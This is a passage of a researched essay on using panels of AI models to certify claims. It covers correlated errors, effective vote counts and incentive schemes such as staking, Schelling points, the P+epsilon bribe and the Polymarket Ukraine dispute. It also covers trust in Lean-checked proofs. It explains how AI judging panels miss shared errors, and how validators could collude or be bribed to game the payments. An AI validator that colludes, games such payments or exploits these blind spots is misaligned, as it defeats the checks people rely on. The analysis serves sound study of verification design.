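The theorem still doesn't apply if we look only at the questions where the evidence misleads. On those questions, the validators' remaining errors are independent in this model, but each validator is right only 20 percent of the time. This violates Condorcet's other condition, competence, and a majority of nine is right on 2 questions in 100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It also describes a weaker theorem that requires only that voters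 be competent more often than they are incompetent. Under that theorem, larger groups still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (October 2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models that had no internet access. Of the questions that almost every model missed, two depended on a 2014 government resolution that the question did not include, and another depended on a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling too recent for the models' training data. Adding more models to the vote could not have supplied these texts if none of the models had read them.

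More evidence could have helped. This suggests that the patient may be better served by a panel in which one validator searches recent case reports and another looks the pair up in a curated database than by a larger panel that answers from memory. The two sources would still share some errors if the database's editors had relied on the same case reports.

### When two validators accept the same false claim

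A certificate does harm when it covers a false claim, so the most useful number for the patient is how often validators accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this event *false agreement* and show what determines it for two validators. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each validator accepts, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. Then

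$$\text{false agreement} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap expected by chance. The second is the extra overlap from *correlated errors*, mistakes that validators make on the same items more often than they would by chance.

Say that one validator accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. With independent errors the second term vanishes, and both accept 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5 percent. With a correlation of 0.3 the result is

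$$0.005 + 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.218 \approx 0.025,$$

or about 2.5 percent. Out of 1,000 false claims, the two validators together pass about 25 instead of 5. In the worst case every mistake of the better validator is also a mistake of the other, all 50 of them pass, and the second vote adds nothing.

A modest correlation between the validators' errors makes the pair pass five times as many false claims as a calculation that assumes independence predicts, but still only half as many as the better validator would pass alone.

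The risk to a patient also depends on how many false claims reach the validators. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 "safe" replies, of which 1,000 are wrong, and, for simplicity, both validators accept all the right ones. About 1 in 180 of the replies accepted by the better validator alone would be wrong. Among replies accepted by both, about 1 in 360 would be wrong if the validators' errors had a correlation of 0.3, and about 1 in 1,800 if their errors were independent.

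### Why mixing model families barely helped

The formula suggests that using more accurate validators, or validators that make different mistakes, would reduce false agreement. Designers often try to get different mistakes by picking models from different makers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this approach on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five collections, including simple comparisons of numbers, popular misconceptions and film reviews.

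The comparison between families used *probes*, simple classifiers that researchers train to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written votes. With one kind of probe, pairs of models from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but their rate of false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9 against 9.8 percent of false claims). With another kind, the correlation was also lower for different families (0.35 against 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9 against 8.4 percent).

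The formula explains most of this. Two of the five families contained only one model each, and these two were less accurate than average, which made mixed pairs look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families:

| Probe | Pairs | Chance overlap, $p_1p_2$ | Overlap from correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
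| First kind | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Second kind | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Second kind | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Mixing model families can reduce only the false agreement that comes from correlated errors, which is about half of the total, and it reduced that part by at most one percentage point. If the model from another family is also slightly less accurate, false agreement by chance increases and cancels some of the gain. False agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs of models, so a designer would do much better to test particular pairs than to choose by family.

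It is uncertain how well these percentages apply to validators that vote in writing. Gorbett and colleagues compared written outputs with the first kind of probe, setting both to accept claims equally often. The rate of false agreement was 13.3 percent for written outputs and 9.1 percent for the probes. Almost all of the difference came from the probes' greater accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written outputs.

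Testing pairs of validators requires claims already known to be true or false, which a network usually doesn't have for the questions its customers ask. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution, which they call a consistency floor. Each validator separately judges a claim and its opposite, which for the patient might be "the two drugs are safe together" and "the two drugs are not safe together". If both validators accept both claims, they must have shared an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true.

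The method misses validators that are consistently wrong. A validator that accepts "safe" and rejects "not safe" doesn't contradict itself, even if the combination is dangerous. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught 30 to 78 percent of the false agreements in written outputs, depending on the collection of claims. A network that passes the check may therefore still have the problem that failing it would reveal.

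### How alike are the models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the broadest survey of shared mistakes, used the stored answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. For each pair of models, it took the multiple-choice questions both got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong option.

On the smaller leaderboard, Helm, when two models both answered a question wrong, they picked the same option 60 percent of the time. Models that picked among the wrong options at random would have matched 33 percent of the time. On the larger leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. One pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, picked the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection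 between them.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. This makes it harder to build a good panel, because the most accurate models are also the most likely to make the same errors.

It is hard to say how much of this overlap comes from similar training. Question writers make some wrong options more tempting than others, so even two strangers who both answered wrongly would pick the same option more than a third of the time. If the answer key is wrong on a question, accurate models will all give the correct answer and appear to share an error. The cause matters less to the patient, who is equally misled if three validators choose the same wrong answer for different reasons.

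### Nine judges and two votes

A pairwise correlation becomes easier to interpret as an *effective number of votes*: how many independent validators would carry the same information as a given panel. The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing nine members of one family is less informative than interviewing nine strangers. For $k$ validators whose errors have an average pairwise correlation of $\phi$,

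$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

If $\phi$ is 0, the panel is worth all $k$ votes, and if $\phi$ is 1, it is worth one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, so

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18.$$

Five of these judges would already be equivalent to 1.95 independent votes. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\phi$, about 2.6 here, so adding more judges with the same correlation would never bring the panel up to three.

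The nine models had to decide whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli used 1,000 sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, and treated the majority label as the right answer. The models' vote was right 72.0 percent of the time. In a simulation, the vote of nine models with the same individual weaknesses but independent errors was right about 94 percent of the time, even after allowing for some pairs being harder for everyone.

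The result held up well when Kohli varied the test. On a second set of sentence pairs, a task about choosing the likelier explanation, and a task about picking the better of two AI replies, the effective number of votes stayed between 1.99 and 2.48. Rewording the instructions hardly changed that number. When the judges reasoned step by step before voting, their errors became more correlated, and accuracy on the original task fell to 69.2 percent. Asking validators to explain themselves in the hope of more careful votes could therefore make their votes less reliable, though one result on one task isn't conclusive.

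Using judges from different companies also did little to prevent shared errors in this study, which used ordinary written votes. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60, while the two OpenAI models in the panel had a correlation of 0.44. Kohli tried giving more accurate judges more weight, and also tried a standard statistical method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither closed more than 11 percent of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one on any of the four tasks.

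Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on the three tasks that had human labels, about twice as many as the panels of models. The method somewhat favours people. Kohli drew ten labels per item from the pooled annotations, so the estimate does not track the same ten people across the whole test. The annotators' majority also defined the right answer, so a misconception shared by most people would have counted as correct. Still, a gap this large is a reason to think that adding one pharmacist to a panel of models could help more than adding another model.

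People themselves dispute some of the sentence pairs in the test, but this ambiguity explains only a little of why the models made the same errors. On the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

### What unanimity is still worth

All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and on these they were right 90.9 percent of the time. On the other 681, the majority was right only 63.1 percent of the time. A network that issued certificates only for unanimous verdicts would have cut its error rate from 28 percent to 9 percent. Naik's much smaller experiment showed the same effect.

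Unanimity is therefore good evidence, but much weaker than it appears. Nine independent judges of this quality would have been wrong on about 0.02 percent of their unanimous verdicts, but the actual rate was 9.1 percent. A reader who sees "9 of 9 validators agree" and concludes that an error is practically impossible is unknowingly assuming that the validators err independently.

But with this filter, the network would have withheld a certificate from more than two thirds of the items, including many that the majority got right.

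### Questions that every model fails

The effective number of votes depends only on how pairs of validators overlap, and this leaves out something important about larger panels. Consider two invented panels of three validators, each of which answers 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions each validator gets wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Questions both members of any pair get wrong | 8 | 8 |
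| Questions all three get wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Questions the majority gets wrong | 8 | 24 |
| Effective number of votes | 2 | 2 |

In Panel A, whenever two validators are wrong, the third is wrong too. In Panel B, at least one validator is always right, but it is often outvoted. The two panels have the same error rates, pairwise correlation (0.25) and effective number of votes. Under majority rule, Panel A is right 92 percent of the time, which is better than three independent validators, while Panel B is right 76 percent of the time, which is worse than any of its members. Under a unanimity rule, Panel B does better because its validators never all agree on a wrong answer, while Panel A's do 8 percent of the time.

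Chen proves that, in general, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often three or more models all fail together. The share of questions that every model fails, which Chen calls $\beta$, limits a panel's accuracy because no way of choosing among wrong answers can produce a right one. A vote or a *router* (a program that picks which model should handle each question) can therefore be right on at most a fraction $1-\beta$ of questions.

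Chen measured this ceiling by testing 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so the ceiling was 94.8 percent. A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2 percent of the problems, but the actual figure was 5.2 percent. The prediction was accurate for pairs and became worse as the pool grew, so pairwise correlation gives the poorest estimate for large panels, where the estimate is most needed.

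The form of the question made a large difference. On each of 130 multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science, at least one of 52 models chose the right option. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked models to write their own answers, there were 10 (12.7 percent) that no model got right. The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 22 percent. But an increase makes sense, because with four options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, perhaps by luck.

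Validator networks that split answers into true-or-false claims give validators even fewer options than multiple choice does, so the members of a large panel will seldom all be wrong. This helps under a unanimity rule, because one dissenter can block a false claim, but under majority rule a lone dissenter is outvoted.

The ceiling is also far above what real panels reach. In the test by Manrique and colleagues, for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer. Reaching that score would require knowing which model to believe on each question. Chen tried four routers for choosing among 15 models on a mixed set of questions. The best captured about 9 percent of the available improvement over the strongest single model, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

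### Panels against their best member

A buyer might reasonably ask whether to bother with a panel at all, when the same money could pay for the best available model. On accuracy alone, the best model usually wins:

| Test | Voters | Majority vote | Best single voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law, Manrique and colleagues | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set, Kohli | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
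| Sentence pairs, second set, Kohli | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation, Kohli | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Choosing the better AI reply, Kohli | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best model on the Colombian questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. The two weakest models on the panel scored below 60 percent, but weak models alone would not explain why voting didn't help. Fifteen independent voters who are each right three times in four would produce a correct majority about 98 percent of the time. When errors are correlated, however, weak models that choose the same wrong option can outvote a strong model that answers correctly.

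Chen found the same effect by forming all 455 possible trios from 15 models. On a hard set of questions, a trio's vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a trade-off because each extra voter may help outvote an error but may also lower the group's average competence.

When Chen removed the differences in quality between models, diversity did help. Three different models of similar accuracy beat three answers from the single best model by 2.7 points on average, and did better in all 60 random divisions of the data. On mathematics problems, where the models' errors were more alike, the advantage shrank to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant. So a panel can improve on one good model if its members are about equally good and fail on different questions, but only by a few points, far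 less than the rise from 80 to 98 percent in Condorcet's arithmetic.

Even in the Colombian test, voting was more accurate than picking one model at random would be on average, so it is too strong to conclude that voting does not help. The 15 models were right 74.6 percent of the time on average. The vote beat that average by almost ten points and outscored 11 of the 15 models. Kohli's panel also beat its average member on the first set of sentence pairs, by 72.0 to 67.5 percent.

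Whether a buyer can do better than picking a model at random depends on what they know. In Kohli's second set of sentence pairs, the best judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which beat the panel by 6.5 points. A buyer who relied on this result and used Claude alone on the first set would have scored 68.3 percent, almost 4 points below the panel, although both sets pose the same kind of task. On Colombian law, choosing a single model would have been safer, because the strongest models stayed near the top in most areas of law and Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than each of the others.

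Finding the best model requires questions with trustworthy answers, and a company can't easily avoid that requirement by letting one model grade the others. Kim and colleagues tried this with the Helm answers and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

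The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this kind of ignorance as one of the main arguments for large groups of human voters. Even if some citizens would judge better than others, nobody can identify them reliably enough to let them decide alone. The argument is weaker for AI validators, because testing a model on several hundred questions is inexpensive and no model has a right to vote. A hospital with a good set of solved drug cases should test the candidate models and favour the strongest. The patient has no such set, and neither does a network that must handle any question a customer sends. For them, a panel is a sensible hedge against picking a poor model.

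Certifying an answer is also different from choosing one. The best model can write the reply while a second model only checks it, and the useful measure is then how many of the first model's mistakes the second exposes by disagreeing. In the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues studied with probes, disagreement exposed about two fifths of the errors made by the more accurate member of each pair. Catching two fifths of dangerous replies easily justifies running a second model, provided that nobody assumes it catches them all.

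### Newer models

AI companies have since replaced the leading models in all of these tests with newer ones. Kohli's judges included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were already old or ageing when the paper appeared in May 2026. The Colombian test used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Chen's newer group included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The error rates are therefore out of date, and the correlations may be too.

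If the pattern that Kim and colleagues found still holds, better models will make fewer mistakes, but a larger proportion of those mistakes will be shared. Under the formula for false agreement, if two validators each accept 10 percent of false claims with a correlation of 0.3, both accept the same false claim 3.7 percent of the time, and the second catches 63 percent of the first one's errors. If each validator improves until it accepts only 2 percent of false claims, while the correlation doubles to 0.6, false agreement falls to 1.2 percent, but the second validator catches only 39 percent of the first one's errors. The patient would be safer with the newer pair, but more of that safety would come from the accuracy of each model and less from their agreement.

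## What happens when validators are paid to match the majority?

An operator whose validator accepts every claim without reading it does no work and still collects fees. To discourage this, validator networks require operators to *stake* a deposit before their validators can vote. The network can *slash* the deposit, or take some or all of it, if a validator misbehaves. But the network usually has no access to the right answer to a customer's question, so it can't punish wrong votes directly and instead compares each vote with the panel's verdict. Operators earn fees when their validators vote with the verdict and lose money when their validators repeatedly vote against it.

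Paying for agreement makes sense for some purposes. *Trust, but Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) describes Gaia, a network of people who run AI models on their own computers, called nodes. Operators in one group promise to run the same model with the same reference documents. Validators send every node the same questions and flag any node whose answers lie far from the rest, and the network may then suspend the node or slash its stake. If most operators are honest, the operator of an outlying node has probably broken that promise. But when validators are checking a claim about the patient's drugs, the one that disagrees may be the only one that has read the right case report.

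### What a lone dissenter earns

Suppose one of the validators is a pharmacist, and she must vote on whether the two drugs are safe together. She has just read a new case report and is 90 percent sure that they are not. She also thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the majority, who haven't seen the report, will vote "safe". The network pays $1 for a vote that matches the verdict and takes $2 for a vote that doesn't. (Real networks often slash only after repeated deviations, but a single vote shows the incentive.)

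| Her vote | Majority votes "safe" (80% likely) | Majority votes "not safe" (20% likely) | Expected result, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | +1 | −2 | +0.40 |
| "Not safe" | −2 | +1 | −1.40 |

She does $1.80 better by voting for the answer she thinks is wrong. In general, if the fee is $f$, the penalty is $s$ and the majority will vote "safe" with probability $q$, then voting "safe" instead of "not safe" gains her

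$$(2q-1)(f+s).$$

This formula doesn't include her 90 percent, so what she knows about the drugs affects her best vote only if she expects the others to know it too. A harsher penalty makes the problem worse. If the network takes $3 for a mismatch, the advantage of conforming rises from $1.80 to $2.40.

Most validators on an AI network are programs, chosen by operators who want to earn money. An operator who wants to match the majority verdict has reason to run the model that agrees most often with the others, which may be the most popular one. The payments would then encourage the shared errors that make a panel of nine worth only about two independent votes.

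### Truth as a meeting point

The argument for paying validators this way comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. *SchellingCoin* (Buterin 2014) starts with two prisoners in separate rooms who will go free only if they pick the same number from a list of eight. Seven of the numbers look random and the other is 100,000. Most people pick 100,000 because they expect the other prisoner to notice it too. A choice that people tend to settle on without communicating is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

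Buterin wanted a way to tell a blockchain about the outside world, such as the price of a currency or the temperature in Berlin. In his scheme, people first submit a scrambled version of their answer, which commits them to it without revealing it, and then reveal the answer in the next round. Everyone whose answer falls in the middle half of all answers earns a reward. Strangers who can't confer are unlikely to settle on the same lie, so each expects the others to report the truth and does the same. Police rely on the same idea when they question suspects separately.

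In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choices come closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A reader who wants to win ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, applies this comparison to token votes, where rational voters have a reason to agree with the majority whether or not it is right.

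Buterin's prisoners and Keynes's readers are paid the same way, but they reach different results because they expect different things of one another. Anyone can look up yesterday's temperature in Berlin, so a voter can safely expect the others to report it. But if most models learned about an obscure drug interaction from the same outdated text, they would naturally converge on that text's answer.

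### A bribe that costs nothing

Buterin saw that anyone with more than half the votes could set the answer, and that someone with 49 percent could probably scare others into following. He also noticed that, in theory, even a tiny bribe should lead everyone to vote for a lie, but he dismissed this as absurd in practice because it is so hard to change what everyone expects.

A year later he took bribery more seriously in *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin 2015), which presents a scheme by the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Suppose the drugs do interact, and a drug company wants a certificate saying they don't. Each validator gets $1 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. The company promises to pay $1.10 to everyone who votes "safe", but only if "safe" loses.

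| Validator's vote | Payment if the majority votes "not safe" | Payment if the majority votes "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| "Not safe" | 1.00 | 0 |
| "Safe", without the bribe | 0 | 1.00 |
| "Safe", with the bribe | 1.10 | 1.00 |

With the bribe on offer, a validator earns more by voting "safe" whatever the others do, even if certain that the plot will fail. If they all vote "safe" for that reason, it wins and the company owes nothing.

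Deposits raise the bribe the company must promise. If a mismatched vote also costs the voter $2, the bribe has to exceed $3 per vote. The attack still costs nothing when it succeeds, but the company has to convince voters that it could pay them if the attack failed. Buterin discusses making the penalty grow as the vote gets closer, so that only an enormously rich attacker could make a believable promise. He suggests that a network could perhaps accept the assumption that nobody that rich will attack it.

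The result assumes that voters care only about money. Buterin points out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness and has survived, possibly because enough of its participants are altruistic. So the payments alone can't guarantee honest votes, but voters might still refuse the bribe.

Spreading the votes among more people may not help. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman argues that bribing a majority of a blockchain's miners can become cheaper when many small miners share the power, because each one has little effect on whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage.

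### The Ukraine minerals market

Polymarket, a website where people bet on real events, has used this kind of voting with large sums at stake. Someone proposes how a bet should settle and posts a bond, typically $750. If nobody challenges the proposal within a set period, it stands. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that people dispute only about 1.5 percent of proposals. Those disputes go to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, whose votes are weighted by the tokens they stake. They commit to their votes secretly before revealing them, as in Buterin's scheme, and those who vote against the result lose some of their staked tokens.

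Polymarket users could bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. Somebody proposed settling the market as "Yes" although the two governments had reached no qualifying agreement. Another participant challenged the proposal, but the token holders upheld "Yes" (Liu, Yang and colleagues, *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, 2026). Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* dates the settlement to March 25. Polymarket conceded that the result went against its users' expectations but refused refunds. The governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the market's deadline.

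There are two accounts of how this happened. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, one large holder swung the outcome by casting many "Yes" votes. A widely repeated estimate from the time was that this holder voted with five million tokens across three accounts, or about a quarter of the votes. Tenadome, a Polymarket user quoted by Cointelegraph, disagreed and blamed the large holders who vote in every dispute. He wrote that they did not bet on Polymarket and had ignored a clarification of the question "to get their rewards and avoid being slashed".

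If Tenadome is right, no attack was needed, because the voters made the choice with the highest payoff in the pharmacist's table. Both accounts could also be true. UMA's threshold is 65 percent, so a holder with a quarter of the votes needed many others to vote the same way, and fear of slashing would have given them a reason to.

In August 2025 UMA's token holders passed UMIP-189, which lets only accounts on an approved list propose outcomes for Polymarket's markets. This should reduce premature proposals like the one in the Ukraine case, but it doesn't change the voting process. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) still describes a system in which any participant can dispute a proposal and token holders decide the outcome.

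Most disputes are much easier than this one. Liu and colleagues found that 54 percent of 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026 ended with the verdict that someone had proposed an answer too early. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five AI models to settle 259 disputed markets, telling them to use only information from before each vote. The best model agreed with UMA 90 percent of the time. This is some evidence that token holders usually reach a sensible answer, although the test treats UMA's verdict as the right one, so a model that correctly said "No" about Ukraine would have been marked wrong.

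### Who holds the votes

Buterin's argument depends on many strangers voting without being able to confer, but UMA's voters can confer. Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025) describes them arguing over disputes in an online chatroom, where a voter can find out how the majority is likely to vote before committing to a vote.

They are also few. In October 2025, according to *SoK*, five wallets controlled 45.6 percent of UMA votes, and 13 wallets together passed the 65 percent threshold. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports that nine wallets cast about half of all the votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. Those votes settled 230 contracts in April 2026 alone, with more than $1 billion in trading between them. One person can own several wallets, so the number of people in control could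 be smaller still. (It could also be larger, if some wallets hold tokens for many owners.)

*Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had bet on the outcome. This makes it harder to accept Tenadome's claim that the voters don't trade on Polymarket, though he was referring only to the largest holders at an earlier date.

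Staking is supposed to make cheating unprofitable even for a small group. Liu and colleagues work out how much stake this takes. If a false verdict would earn the cheaters $\pi$, and they need a fraction $\alpha$ of the votes to get it, the total stake behind the vote must be at least

$$r = \frac{\pi}{\alpha}.$$

With UMA's threshold of 65 percent, deterring a false verdict worth $6.5 million requires at least $10 million of total stake. Liu and colleagues found that 24 of 3,029 disputed markets required more stake than UMA's voters had. They measured the possible gain by the total value of open bets, which probably overstates what any one group could win.

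The formula also assumes that cheaters lose their stake, but under UMA's rules successful cheaters keep theirs. Because the majority defines the correct answer, the system slashes those who voted for the truth. To deter cheating, UMA relies on the idea that a corrupt verdict should damage confidence in the token and reduce the value of the cheaters' holdings. Liu and colleagues object that this loss isn't tied to what the cheaters gain from a particular bet and doesn't compensate their victims. A lower token price would also make the next attack cheaper.

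### Paying for something other than agreement

The network could reward the pharmacist for what she knows by mixing in test claims, whose answers it already has, and scoring votes on them against the truth. If she can't tell which claims are tests, then under the payments in her example, honesty pays only when at least 43 percent of claims like hers are tests. If only one in twenty were a test, the fee and penalty on tests would have to be about 14 times as large as on other claims. The network also needs right answers to hard questions, including some that most validators get wrong, because textbook questions would catch a lazy validator but wouldn't encourage anyone to contradict a popular mistake.

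Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed *peer prediction* in 2005, a payment method that doesn't require knowing the right answers. It pays a validator according to how well her report helps predict another validator's report. A later variant pays two validators according to how much more often their votes match on the same claim than on unrelated claims. Two validators who accept everything match 100 percent of the time in both cases, so they earn nothing. If two careful validators match on 90 percent of shared claims and 50 percent of unrelated ones, their pay is based on the 40-point difference.

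The scheme works if validators' votes match mainly because of the truth. But two copies of one model also match when they make the same mistakes, and the scheme would pay them for those matches. Validators could even agree to reject every claim about a drug whose name begins with a letter from A to M and accept the rest. If that rule rejected half the claims, they would match on all the shared claims and half of the unrelated ones, and earn more than the careful pair.

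Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum* (2004) lets a minority answer win. Each validator gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The scheme rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Say that 30 percent of validators vote "not safe" when the group had predicted 10 percent, and 70 percent vote "safe" when it had predicted 90. The answers score

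$$\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1} \approx 1.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \ln\frac{0.7}{0.9} \approx -0.25,$$

so the dissenters do better. (Validators also earn something for accurate predictions.) The idea is that people who know about the case report also know that most others haven't read it, while people who haven't read it barely expect anyone to vote "not safe". Prelec's proof assumes a large group whose members start from the same background beliefs, treat their own opinion as a clue to other people's and don't collude. A panel of three validators is far too small for it.

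Drawing each panel at random from a large pool makes it harder for a small group to arrange a majority. If 20 percent of the pool is colluding, the colluders win a majority on a panel of nine about 2 percent of the time, but at 45 percent they win 38 percent of the time. So the method relies on colluders being well short of half the pool and unable to enter it under many false names. Choosing validators in proportion to their stake removes the advantage of using false names, but it gives more seats to whoever has more money. Random selection doesn't stop Miller's bribe, because the attacker can make the offer to whoever is drawn.

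Appeals change what a validator has to predict. In the system that Liu and colleagues propose, the token vote still settles the bet at once, but the voters' stake stays locked for a period in which anyone can post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to look at the vote. If the reviewer finds that the verdict was false, the people who voted for it lose their stake, which goes to compensate those they harmed, so cheaters can lose money even after winning the vote.

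Their proof that cheating is unprofitable assumes that somebody appeals every manipulated verdict in time and that the reviewer always judges correctly. It also assumes that the question has one correct answer, but some questions don't. In June 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that a market was in dispute over whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Slashing people for choosing the wrong reading makes little sense if the wording supports both.

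For the patient's drugs, the reviewer might be a board of clinical pharmacologists. The pharmacist could then safely vote "not safe" if she expected the board to read the case report and agree with her. Her best vote would depend on what she expects the board to decide rather than on what she guesses the other validators think.

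## How far does machine-checked proof remove the need for trust?

Mathematicians can settle some questions without relying on expert agreement, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in enough detail. One wrong step invalidates the proof, no matter who endorsed it. Formal proof is therefore the strongest case for trusting a process instead of a source. It faced a severe test in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs far too long for anyone to read.

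*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had used AI to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in 11 days.

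### How Lean checks a proof

Anthropic used Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and volunteers have since built Mathlib, a Lean library with nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite.

Lean treats a proof as a piece of data, and a theorem as a description of the kind of data its proof must be. For example, a proof that every multiple of 4 is even works like a function that takes a number and a proof that the number is a multiple of 4, and returns a proof that the number is even. For 12, the second input is a proof that 12 = 4 × 3. The function can't be applied to 10, because there is no proof that 10 is a multiple of 4. A component of Lean called the *kernel* checks that every input in a proof is of the right kind,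 and a proof of a hard theorem contains a vast number of these inputs.

The kernel checks a proof the same way whether a professor, a search program or a language model wrote it, so mathematicians can accept a proof from an author they have no reason to trust. The check is mechanical, even if the author needed months to find the proof.

Lean, unlike some proof assistants, also keeps the finished proof, so people can export it and check it with other programs. Lawrence Paulson, who co-created the rival assistant Isabelle, considers Lean's enormous stored proofs unnecessary. *Why not just use Lean?* (Paulson, 2026) credits the computer scientist Robin Milner with discovering that a system can do without stored proofs if its programming language lets only the kernel's rules create a theorem. Stored proofs take up a lot of memory, but they let a sceptic check a result without relying on the author's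 copy of Lean.

### What "checked in Lean" can mean

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, warns that people should ask several questions before they accept a theorem because it comes with Lean code. He set out four in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog:

1. Does the statement in Lean match the theorem in words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
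4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in Lean?

To illustrate the first question, Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n$ is 3 or more. His version looks right, but it covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. It is therefore false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$.

The opposite mistake, proving a statement that is easier than the one in the paper, is more dangerous. The Lean community's guidelines, *Did you prove it?*, warn that an author can even redefine the natural numbers so that a claim looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but means something else.

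Mismatches like this are common. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to Buzzard, the code for about 38 of them does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it does.

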